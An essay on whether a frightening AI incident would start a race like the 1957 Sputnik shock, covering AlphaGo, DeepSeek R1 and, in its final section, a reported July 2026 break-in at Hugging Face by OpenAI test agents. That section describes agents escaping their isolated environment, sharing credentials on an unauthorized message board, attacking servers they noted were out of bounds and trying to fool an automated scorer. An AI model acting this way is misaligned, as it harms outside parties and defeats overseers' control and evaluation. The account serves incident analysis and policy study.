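# How a frightening AI incident would differ from the Sputnik shock

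## What the Sputnik shock was and why it started a race

The Sputnik shock was the alarm in the United States after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957, and the policies that followed. Within a year the US government had founded a civilian space agency and a military research agency, put federal money into science teaching, and entered an open competition with the Soviet Union in rocketry. Pundits still declare a new "Sputnik moment" every few years, according to *Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. They mean an event that seems to show a country falling behind a rival in technology.

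People cite the Sputnik shock as proof that a technological fright makes a country race. That inference now matters for artificial intelligence, where the fright may come from an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorized. Whether such an incident would push countries into a race as Sputnik did depends on what exactly pushed them in 1957. The usual account of Sputnik doesn't help much with that question, partly because some of it is wrong.

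### The year after the launch

Officially, the Sputnik launch was part of the International Geophysical Year, a program of joint research on the earth that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Nearly 70 countries took part, and the program's governing body had asked for satellites in October 1954. The White House promised one on 29 July 1955, according to NASA's chronology, and a Soviet academician promised another four days later.

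Sputnik lifted off from Soviet Central Asia at 10:26 p.m. Moscow time, according to NASA's *Sputnik Night*, and Radio Moscow announced it about three hours later. The satellite was an aluminum sphere 58 centimeters across that weighed 83.6 kilograms and orbited the earth about every 98 minutes. It carried a radio transmitter but no scientific instruments, and its batteries ran out on 26 October. A second Sputnik went up on 3 November with a dog on board and a payload of 508 kilograms, about six times the weight of the first satellite.

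The United States responded in several steps. President Eisenhower, who insisted in public that the satellite did not worry him, appointed a science adviser on 7 November, and the next day the Defense Department authorized the Army to prepare a satellite launch as a backup to the Navy's Vanguard rocket. On 25 November Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings at which 73 witnesses testified. Vanguard exploded at its launch pad on 6 December. The Army put its satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on the night of 31 January 1958, 119 days after Sputnik, and a radiation detector aboard it helped the physicist James Van Allen discover the radiation belts around the earth.

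New institutions took a little longer. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958, and DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* lists its first fields as space technology, missile defense and solid propellants. Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency on 2 April and signed the law on 29 July, and NASA opened on 1 October. According to its own history, NASA began with 8,240 staff and about $340 million. Of those staff, 8,000 came from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, an older research body whose annual budget NASA puts at $100 million. The new agency was at first mostly the old one with more than three times the money, some of which Eisenhower had transferred from other space programs.

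President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September 1958. It provided more than a billion dollars for science teaching, according to the public broadcaster WVIA (2007). The analogy depends on why Congress voted for the act, not on whether the country spent the money well.

### How to test an analogy

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advise officials who reach for a precedent in a hurry. They suggest listing the similarities between then and now alongside the differences. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of how American leaders reasoned about Vietnam, supports this advice. Khong argues that policymakers tend to pick a precedent for its surface resemblance, then take both a diagnosis and a remedy from it before looking closely at the case in front of them.

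A difference between the two columns weakens the inference from one case to the other only if the feature in question helped to cause the outcome. A difference that does weaken it is called a disanalogy. Sputnik's round shape and Friday launch, for example, do not matter to the comparison because neither helped to cause the race. For each feature of the 1957 case, we therefore need to ask what it contributed to the race and whether the race would have happened without it.

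Any account of which features of Sputnik started the race will be rough, because there was only one Sputnik and its features all arrived together. Nobody can rerun October 1957 with one feature missing, but a few neighboring episodes come close enough to help.

### Seven features and what each one did

Seven features of the Sputnik shock may explain why it started a race. The satellite was a rival's success, a single state claimed it, and anyone could see or hear it. It implied a missile threat but hurt nobody. The way to catch up was obvious, more work on rockets addressed the fear, and the United States had unused capacity.

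Sputnik alarmed Americans because a rival had launched it. A satellite of the same weight from Britain would presumably have been a curiosity. A note accompanying the National Archives' *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) attributes the worry at that White House meeting to growing competition with the Soviet Union in high technology, not to any great Soviet advance in science. Some officials had seen satellites as a competition for years. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, quotes a May 1955 memo in which Nelson Rockefeller, then an assistant to Eisenhower, called the first satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose." It also mattered that the launch succeeded. Moscow had said it would announce a launch only once the satellite was safely in orbit, so Americans would hear about Soviet successes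 but not failures.

An event's national author is the country that claims credit for it or that others hold responsible for it. Sputnik's only national author was the Soviet Union, and nobody disputed this. Pravda's *Announcement of the First Satellite* (1957) credited Soviet research institutes and design bureaus, and Soviet commentary soon began crediting Communism. The launch quickly became a foreign policy problem for the United States. In the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October, Christian Herter of the State Department reported that even the best allies wanted assurance that the Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States, while neutral countries were congratulating themselves on their neutrality. People were treating an engineering result as a measure of which government was ahead, and they expected the one behind to respond.

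The best evidence on visibility comes from an earlier test of the R-7, the rocket type that would carry Sputnik. On 21 August 1957 it made its first successful flight as an intercontinental missile. Moscow announced the test within a week, and TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) ran on page 2 of Pravda. If military danger plus a national claim were enough to set off the shock, it should have come in August, because the missile, unlike the satellite, could kill Americans. The announcement did cause some concern, and within three days a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA for a briefing. But the agency could neither confirm nor deny the Soviet claim, as Ryan and Keeley report, and some American commentators doubted it.

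Six weeks after the August missile test, nobody could doubt Sputnik. Radio amateurs picked up the satellite's beep, and broadcasters carried it into American homes within hours, according to the National Park Service. People also went outside to look for a moving point of light, though NASA notes that most of them saw the rocket's large core stage rather than the small satellite. Sputnik had passed over the United States twice, unnoticed, before Radio Moscow announced it. The comparison with August is imperfect, since Sputnik was also the first object of its kind and a missile test was not much of a spectacle. Still, the August test is about the closest historical case to a Sputnik that the public could not see or hear, and it did not start a race.

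Sputnik would have caused much less alarm if the rocket that launched it, the R-7, had not also been a missile. According to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik*, experts told journalists, who told the public, that a country able to orbit a satellite could land a warhead on Washington, and that a country without that ability could not hit back. Senator Richard Russell, chair of the Armed Services Committee, declared that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon." This was a considerable exaggeration. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* notes that the Soviet Union only ever deployed four R-7s as missiles and soon withdrew them because they took too long to prepare and were easy to attack.

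The satellite hurt nobody. It flew over practically every nation on earth without drawing a protest, which privately pleased the administration because it set a useful precedent for American reconnaissance satellites. Its harmlessness probably helped the race too, because without victims there was no inquest and no cause to ask whether rocketry was too dangerous to continue. The only evidence for this is the absence of such questions, but the inference is fairly safe.

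A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger believable to the public or to governments. Sputnik was a warning shot, and the danger it made believable was an enemy's rocket working perfectly. An event could also be a warning shot about a technology going wrong in its owner's hands, and there is no reason to assume that people would respond to that as they did to Sputnik.

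The United States also had a clear goal for catching up, which was to put its own satellite in orbit. Any newspaper reader could tell whether it had done so. As George Reedy, an aide to Johnson, put it, "Now we are trying to catch up to their satellite" (quoted in Air Force Magazine, 2007). Weight was a second measure of progress, and Sputnik weighed 184 pounds. An American military official at a congress in Barcelona said that if it weighed 18 pounds the Soviets were ahead, and if it weighed 180 he was scared.

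A clear goal explains the rush to launch Explorer 1 better than it explains what came afterwards, because the race continued after Explorer 1 met that goal. People had already proposed further firsts in space, each as easy to recognize as the last. Delegates in Barcelona were talking about manned flight and hitting the Moon as soon as they heard about Sputnik. Six days after Sputnik's launch, Arthur Larson, the head of the U.S. Information Agency, suggested the same two things at the National Security Council, though he admitted he was not sure he believed his own argument. Explorer 1's success then encouraged the people who wanted a crash program to reach the Moon.

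All of this led to a race only because the remedy for the fear was to build more rockets. If the United States had responded to Sputnik by giving up rocketry, the Soviet missile would still have been there, and the Americans would have had less to deter it with. Even Eisenhower, who disliked the idea of a space race, wanted missiles. He told congressional leaders in February 1958 that he would "rather have a good Redstone," an Army missile, "than be able to hit the moon." There was a small opportunity to cooperate, since Moscow had offered to carry American instruments on a Soviet satellite. But Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Council that the administration was inclined to find a good reason to refuse, because American instruments were better and the United States would lose more than it gained. Of the seven features, this one seems the most essential, because it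 is hard to see what the race would have consisted of if building more rockets had made Americans feel less safe. Without Sputnik's beep, there might still have been a slower, quieter competition in missiles, which both sides were building anyway.

The United States was able to launch a satellite soon after Sputnik because the Army had spare rockets. In 1955 the administration had chosen between an Army proposal that used the existing Redstone rocket and the Navy's Vanguard, two of whose stages were still under development. It chose Vanguard, which promised better instruments and kept the satellite separate from secret missile work, although the Army could have been ready a year earlier. The Army was then under orders to make no satellite plans. *HISTORY*, an account of the Jupiter missile program, records that the secretary of the Army renewed his offer three days after Sputnik and pointed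 out that eight Jupiter-C rockets, a type developed from the Redstone, were available. Eisenhower asked for one of them on 8 October. The order took a month to reach the Army's rocket team in Alabama, and Explorer 1 was in orbit 84 days after that. Without those rockets, the public would have watched Vanguard fail and then waited, and the alarm might have faded or become much worse. The spare rockets also made the defeat look like the result of the administration's choice, which an opposition party could use against it.

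### Two corrections, and what politics added

Sputnik surprised the American public and press more than it surprised the government. In December 1955 the CIA had projected a simple Soviet satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it judged the Soviets capable of launching one by the end of the year. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told the National Security Council on 10 October that the launch had not been a surprise.

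The CIA's defenders can overstate how well it predicted the launch. According to the agency's summary of its declassified files, its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. But Ryan and Keeley, who are not hostile to the agency, cite a memo of 5 July in which Dulles wrote that the evidence did not support any statement of probability about the timing. They also quote an internal review from 1958, which conceded that analysts had estimated what the Soviets could do but had not predicted that they would do it. On this evidence, the government expected a Soviet satellite by about the end of 1957 but did not know the day.

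Sputnik could shock the public without surprising the government because the public lacked the government's information. Eisenhower stayed calm partly because photographs from secret U-2 flights indicated that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles. In November, Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he declined. Meanwhile, the New York Times was mentioning Sputnik in eleven articles a day.

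Moscow gave Sputnik full publicity only after the foreign reaction, so it is also a simplification to say that the Soviets staged the launch as a propaganda stroke. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, wanted to be first and had his team working around the clock to beat a scientific meeting in October, but his political superiors were less excited. Smithsonian Magazine's *We Shocked the World* recalls that Pravda's first report took up as much space as an item about Marshal Zhukov's visit to Yugoslavia. Cosmosphere's *For Some, Sputnik 1 Was No Big Deal Until It Was* dates the banner headline to 6 October, and HeraldNet's *Scientists reveal secrets behind space shot that rocked world* adds that Pravda quoted extensive foreign praise under it. The Moscow Times' *Space Race Started With a Cosmic Blunder* (2017) says that full front-page coverage came only on 9 October. The accounts disagree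 about the date but agree that the foreign reaction came before the full publicity.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then told his engineers to launch another satellite in time for the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) credits the outcry in the American press with persuading the Soviets to launch it. American alarm thus helped bring about Sputnik 2, a heavier satellite that gave Americans further cause for alarm. When Dulles told the Council that Khrushchev had moved "all his propaganda guns into place," he saw the Soviet propaganda effort but not how American alarm had encouraged it.

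Some items on the list therefore depended more on politics than others. The radio signal, the R-7 and the eight spare Jupiter-Cs all existed on the evening of 4 October, regardless of what anyone said about them. Moscow made the national claim quietly at first, then more forcefully after hearing Washington's reaction. The catch-up goal owed even more to politics. Eisenhower held that the United States had a good satellite plan and would stick to it. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, urged the Council to avoid a race to do everything before the Russians did, and the Council formally noted the importance of keeping to the existing program. If the country had accepted that position, launching an American satellite in 1958 would have meant finishing a project on schedule, but other influential people said it was a matter of catching up, and it became one.

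Johnson was the most effective of them. According to one of his aides, he began planning a public investigation on the night of the launch because he saw an issue that mattered to the country and could also advance his career and his party. As late as the November hearings, Quarles testified that Sputnik had not accelerated American rocket programs and that they did not need accelerating. Johnson criticized this as complacency, remarking that Americans were being promised cake with whipped cream on it. The administration was still trying not to race for at least those first seven weeks, when all seven features were already in place.

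Part of the response to Sputnik was what scholars of international relations call securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The clearest case is the National Defense Education Act. The Senate had passed bills for federal aid to education in each of the three previous Congresses, and all of them had died in the House, according to a Senate history quoted in STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of National Defense Education Act*. On the day Sputnik was launched, Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, wrote to his chairman, Lister Hill, to remind him of this and suggest promoting an education bill as a defense measure. Representative Carl Elliott, who also wanted federal aid to education, reacted similarly. A colleague interviewed in WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates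 in U.S. classrooms* recalled him saying, "This is our chance to do something." According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Hill and Elliott put "National Defense" in the bill's title. The bill passed with votes from both parties less than eleven months after the launch.

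## AlphaGo and DeepSeek: AI successes that were called Sputnik moments

In March 2016 and again in May 2017, Google's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Two months after the second match, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best, and American technology stocks lost a trillion dollars in a day. Commentators called both AlphaGo's wins and DeepSeek's release Sputnik moments. In each case, as in 1957, a rival's success caused the fright, so these are the AI events most likely to have repeated the Sputnik pattern.

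### Did AlphaGo cause China's AI plan?

AlphaGo was a Go program from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Go has simple rules but more possible positions than atoms in the known universe, and no earlier program had played it at champion level. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea four games to one, then Ke Jie of China, the world's top player, three to none.

On 20 July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), China aimed to match the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some fields by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The 2020 output target for the core AI industry was 150 billion yuan, about ten times what one market research firm expected for 2017.

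The best-known version of the Sputnik claim comes from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, whose book *AI Superpowers* (2018) calls AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment. He reports that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the games against Lee Sedol, and that China's national AI plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat. He ran a venture capital fund in Beijing's technology district, so he had a financial stake in the boom he was describing. He concedes that the excitement did not quite match the American reaction to Sputnik.

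The Ke Jie match came too late to have prompted the plan, though his defeat may have added a paragraph or some urgency. On 12 March 2017, more than two months before the match, the science minister, Wan Gang, said that Beijing was already drafting a national AI plan and setting up a special fund, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017). In late June he said the draft was done, as Meng Jing reported in *Beijing set out artificial intelligence development plans*. The State Council completed the text on 8 July, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

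Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo, sixteen months before the plan, is a much better candidate for a Sputnik moment. Ding reports that it produced the year's biggest spike in Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence." In April 2016 military thinkers, some from the Central Military Commission, held a workshop on what the match implied for command decisions in war. Two professors who advised the government on the plan also used the words "Sputnik moment" and said that the match had made officials reconsider China's AI strategy.

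Much of this story depends on those two professors' account. Ding takes it from a New York Times report of July 2017, and Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* and Axios' *China declares AI war with US* (2017) rely on the same report. All three therefore trace back to two unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper. The professors were in a position to know, but in Quartz's retelling they claimed only that the Go defeats "played a role."

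China also had AI policies before AlphaGo. *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017), a brief written before the plan came out, traces them to a science program of February 2006 that gave priority to smart robots and sensors. In May 2016, two months after Lee Sedol lost, four agencies published a three-year AI plan that built on an existing internet initiative. Two months is very little time for four agencies to agree on a plan, so they had probably started work on it before the match.

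According to Ding's chronology, the Chinese government announced fifteen "megaprojects" in July 2016, four months after the AlphaGo match. These were areas of technology that would get substantial long-term funding, and AI was not one of them. If AlphaGo had struck Chinese officials the way Sputnik struck the US Congress, AI should have been on that list. But the government added AI in February 2017, so something changed officials' minds in those seven months, and AlphaGo may have been part of it.

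AlphaGo was not the only possible influence on the Chinese plan. In October 2016 the Obama administration released the first of three reports on AI, and Ding cites analysts who noticed that the plan resembled them. Chinese engineers also made a proposal called AI 2.0. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) lists AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol among several breakthroughs that had raised expectations. Pan gives more weight to sensors, big data, and demand from cities and industry, and argues that such conditions have always driven AI more strongly than research has. His reasons are worth taking seriously because he went on to head the committee advising on AI strategy, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Still, he would have been unlikely to admit to wounded national pride in an engineering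 journal.

Lee Sedol's defeat probably sped up or enlarged a policy that was already on its way. Bureaucratic interests helped too. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argue in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) that the driving force behind the plan was the science ministry, which was losing influence and tied AI to nearly every program it had. Lister Hill and Carl Elliott similarly used Sputnik to pass an education bill they already wanted.

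After AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, South Korea's government responded by investing 1 trillion won in AI research, according to Gabriele de Seta. AlphaGo came from Google, a company from an allied country, so a public defeat by an impressive machine can apparently make a government spend money even when no hostile power is behind it. Some of what looks like rivalry in the Chinese response may also have come from realizing that the technology worked.

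American commentators then adopted the label too, calling the Chinese plan a Sputnik moment for Washington, according to the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*. In the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding predicted that influential people would continue to treat China as a bogeyman or a Sputnik-like wake-up call even if its abilities fell short of the hype.

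### DeepSeek R1 and the week of the alarm

DeepSeek, a company backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a difficult American high school mathematics examination, compared with 79.2% for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. Anyone could use R1 for free, and anyone with enough hardware could download and run it.

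R1 was impressive, but its reported training cost frightened people more. The famous figure of $5.6 million is for V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers the final training run but not the earlier experiments. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the London defense think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts compares this figure with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but adds that DeepSeek's overall costs, including hardware, labor and experiments, were significantly higher. The two figures were calculated differently, so their ratio means little. DeepSeek probably did train a good model cheaply.

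DeepSeek had published that figure in December 2024, but the stock market did not react for a month. In late January, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. On 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at that point the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. People reacted to what they could see for themselves rather than to the first announcement, as they had in 1957, when they reacted to the Soviet satellite rather than to the missile test announced that August.

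According to the RUSI commentary, investors worried that good models might need fewer chips than the market had assumed, and that American companies might face stronger Chinese competition. Only the second worry resembles the reaction to Sputnik. The first is a reason to spend less, and investors in 1957 were not worried that rockets might turn out to be cheap.

The label came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote on X on 26 January that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment." Like Kai-Fu Lee, he had invested in AI companies. *This is China's Sputnik moment* (Meng, 2023), a study based on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities, found that international capital and the Chinese state had come to use similar language about AI. Something similar was happening in the United States. A race suits investors who want money and light regulation for the industry, and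 officials who want a national mission. Andreessen may still have been right, but his post is weak evidence that the public was alarmed.

President Trump, a week into his second term, said on the day of the crash that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call" for American industry. Unlike Lyndon Johnson, who did not describe Sputnik as good news, Trump also said that cheaper methods would be a good thing.

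### What the United States did afterwards

Several American measures that look like a response to DeepSeek began before the alarm. The Biden administration first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In October 2023 it extended the controls to the H800 chips on which DeepSeek trained its models, but DeepSeek had already acquired them. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion program of data centers, on 21 January 2025, one day after R1's release, but a project of that size must have been planned earlier.

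A Republican administration with close ties to the technology industry would very likely have proposed most of the AI Action Plan of July 2025 without R1. Trump ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before the crash, in an executive order that already made American dominance in AI the goal and gave officials 180 days to write it. The plan is the case most easily mistaken for a response to the scare, because the White House titled it *Winning the Race* and published it six months afterward. Its roughly 90 actions include faster permits for data centers, fewer regulations, exports of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

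DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in two smaller parts of the plan. One calls for leading American models that anyone can download, and its link to DeepSeek is an inference from how R1 had embarrassed American companies in that field. The other directs the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. This part is almost certainly connected to DeepSeek, and the department published an evaluation of the company's models that autumn.

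The measures most clearly traceable to DeepSeek mention it by name. Texas banned the app from state government devices on 31 January, and members of Congress introduced a bill in early February to ban it from federal devices. These were attempts to keep a foreign product out, and nothing comparable to NASA followed.

US export policy after DeepSeek did not resemble the response to Sputnik either. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier rules, but in July it agreed to let them resume. A government still panicked by DeepSeek's January release would be unlikely to have done that.

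### How well the two events fit the 1957 pattern

The table compares both events with the seven features of the Sputnik shock.

| Feature in 1957 | AlphaGo, seen from China | DeepSeek R1, seen from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A rival succeeded | Partly: an American company's program, built in London | Yes |
| One state claimed the success | No | Not at the launch, which was a company's |
| Anyone could see it | Yes in 2016, but China blocked live coverage in 2017 | Yes, through a free app |
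| It implied a military threat and hurt nobody | Military planners saw a threat; no victims | The main fear was commercial; no victims |
| There was an obvious way to catch up | Deadlines and output targets, but no single feat | Little to catch up with |
| More of the technology eased the fear | Yes | Yes, for the government; less clearly for investors |
| The frightened country had unused capacity | Companies and venture capital, but weak in chips | Plenty of chips and money, mostly in use already |

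The biggest gap in both columns is the catch-up goal. In his part of the 2017 analysis with Triolo and Webster, Rogier Creemers wrote that the Chinese plan was not a moonshot and compared it to a child's letter to Santa, with many wishes and little about how to get them. It was also harder to check whether China had become the "primary" center of AI innovation than whether a satellite was in orbit. In 2025, OpenAI already had a model as good as R1, so the United States had no catch-up goal comparable to launching Explorer 1.

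Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, argues that DeepSeek's R1 was no technical advance on existing models. Its real effect, he argues, was economic, because it showed that companies could match the best chatbots with less money and worse chips. He thinks the analogy reflects American anxieties more than it describes DeepSeek, and that the same model from an American university would have won praise without the global uproar. That is a good argument against the panic, but it makes R1 look more like Sputnik, which also alarmed Americans because of who had launched it.

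The RUSI commentary sets a stricter test for a real Sputnik moment, which is that China must surpass American capabilities. Roberts found little sign of that. He noted that Western companies could copy DeepSeek's published methods and run them on more computing power, and that DeepSeek's own founder had called access to chips the company's biggest problem. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* likewise doubts that such spectacles show China closing the gap. This was a sensible judgment about who was ahead, but the test is too strict for deciding whether an event can start a race. Americans in 1957 overestimated the Soviet lead in missiles, and their fear was enough to start one.

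One could also argue that the comparison understates the challenge from Chinese AI. Americans could only listen to Sputnik, whereas any company in the world can download a Chinese model and build a product on it. Roberts describes a related danger, in which Chinese firms pull ahead by putting cheap AI into factories, cities and offices while American firms pursue ever larger models. In the long run that might matter more than Sputnik did. But Roberts himself says it would happen slowly, and a country that loses ground over ten years may never have a sudden shock like the Sputnik launch on 4 October.

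*Beyond Sputnik*, published in July 2026 by People's Daily Online, the web edition of the Communist Party's main newspaper, rejects the Sputnik comparison altogether. It accuses Western analysts of forcing DeepSeek into a Cold War story in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and presents the "DeepSeek Moment" as the product of an ancient civilization that shares its technology for everyone's benefit. This is partly fair, since DeepSeek gave R1 away, while the Soviet Union did not publish the design of the R-7. But the claim that China doesn't innovate to outcompete rivals is hard to square with a government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The article also turns a hedge fund's model into a national achievement a year and a half after Americans had started treating it as one, much as the full Soviet celebration of Sputnik followed the alarm abroad.

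Roberts predicted in early 2025 that China was unlikely to overtake the United States in advanced AI in the medium term, provided that more computing power kept producing better models. As of October 2026, he has been right. American companies have the most capable models, and the best Chinese ones trail them by a clear margin, although Chinese companies lead among models that anyone can download. Even so, *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026), a July 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, still described a model trained in China as today's equivalent of Sputnik.

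People seem to compare an event to Sputnik when a rival has achieved something impressive, which limits what these cases can show about an AI incident. AlphaGo won a board game and R1 did mathematics at low cost, and each time the natural response was to want an AI at least as good. Officials in Beijing in 2016 and Washington in 2025 did not have to answer to victims or decide whether the system that caused the alarm should keep running. These conditions favor a race about as much as any could, yet most of the policy that followed was already in preparation.

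## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: an accident with a domestic author

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. For a week afterwards, OpenAI did not know that the test had spread to Hugging Face's servers. Because the break-in was an accident, it is a better case for comparing a frightening AI incident with Sputnik than AlphaGo or DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed people by working as their makers intended.

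### The attack and how OpenAI traced it

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. But from 8 July, agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in a software service inside OpenAI's research network. They also set up an unauthorized message board, where they traded requests, discoveries and login credentials.

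Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that about 10,000 agents were launched, with roughly 1,200 on the shared message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The number launched is the least certain, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives it as "tens of thousands." About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

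On 10 July one agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Using these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software, the agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

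Hugging Face published that disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it made the connection because agents had by then moved on to attacking OpenAI. Their activity set off a security alert on 19 July. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July. It published the technical report on 26 August, the same day METR published its investigation, conducted with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

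### Many causes

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik deliberately in October 1957, so nobody needed an inquiry to explain why it was in orbit. The Hugging Face break-in resulted from faults at several companies, and it probably would not have happened without some of those faults.

The test encouraged cheating. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the required way. OpenAI let many agents keep trying for days anyway. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

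OpenAI had also switched off the filters that its commercial products use to block dangerous hacking. This made sense for measuring hacking ability, since refusals would hide what the model could do, but it made safety depend more on the isolation. In experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing its own product, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

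Other faults lay outside OpenAI. The agents escaped through a service made by JFrog, a software company, although OpenAI had given them a shared login to an earlier installation of it. Hugging Face's data-processing software let a malicious dataset run code on its servers. Hugging Face announced afterwards that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not happened on the weekend of the attack.

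OpenAI also had several chances to intervene through its monitoring. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked the software service offline. OpenAI's repair accidentally erased the message board, and the company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not realize that agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on several warning signs.

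Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. They spent days looking for a way to fool this scorer, and they searched Hugging Face partly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI had never installed the check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

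Many agents also acknowledged in writing that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found at least one agent that declined to take part for ethical reasons, but such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. OpenAI traced some of this conduct to training that had rewarded agents for solving tasks by unauthorized means.

OpenAI and METR give somewhat different accounts of the motive. OpenAI mostly describes agents looking for the answers to their tasks. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and Painter told the senators that the hack was an offshoot of this larger effort. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, METR classified about 60% as mainly focused on the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR used GPT-5.6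 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, to do the classifying and had no time to check the results in detail.

Among the causes of the break-in, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the models' behavior. It lists cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. The technical report adds that this was a rare combination of events. METR's explanation starts with the impossible tasks, which led agents to look for ways to cheat and, through that search, to find the message board.

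METR's emphasis partly reflects what OpenAI allowed it to investigate. OpenAI asked METR to consider whether the test had contributed, but the agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, and how OpenAI handled its own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that this took out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. So there is good independent evidence about what the agents did, but much less about what OpenAI's managers decided.

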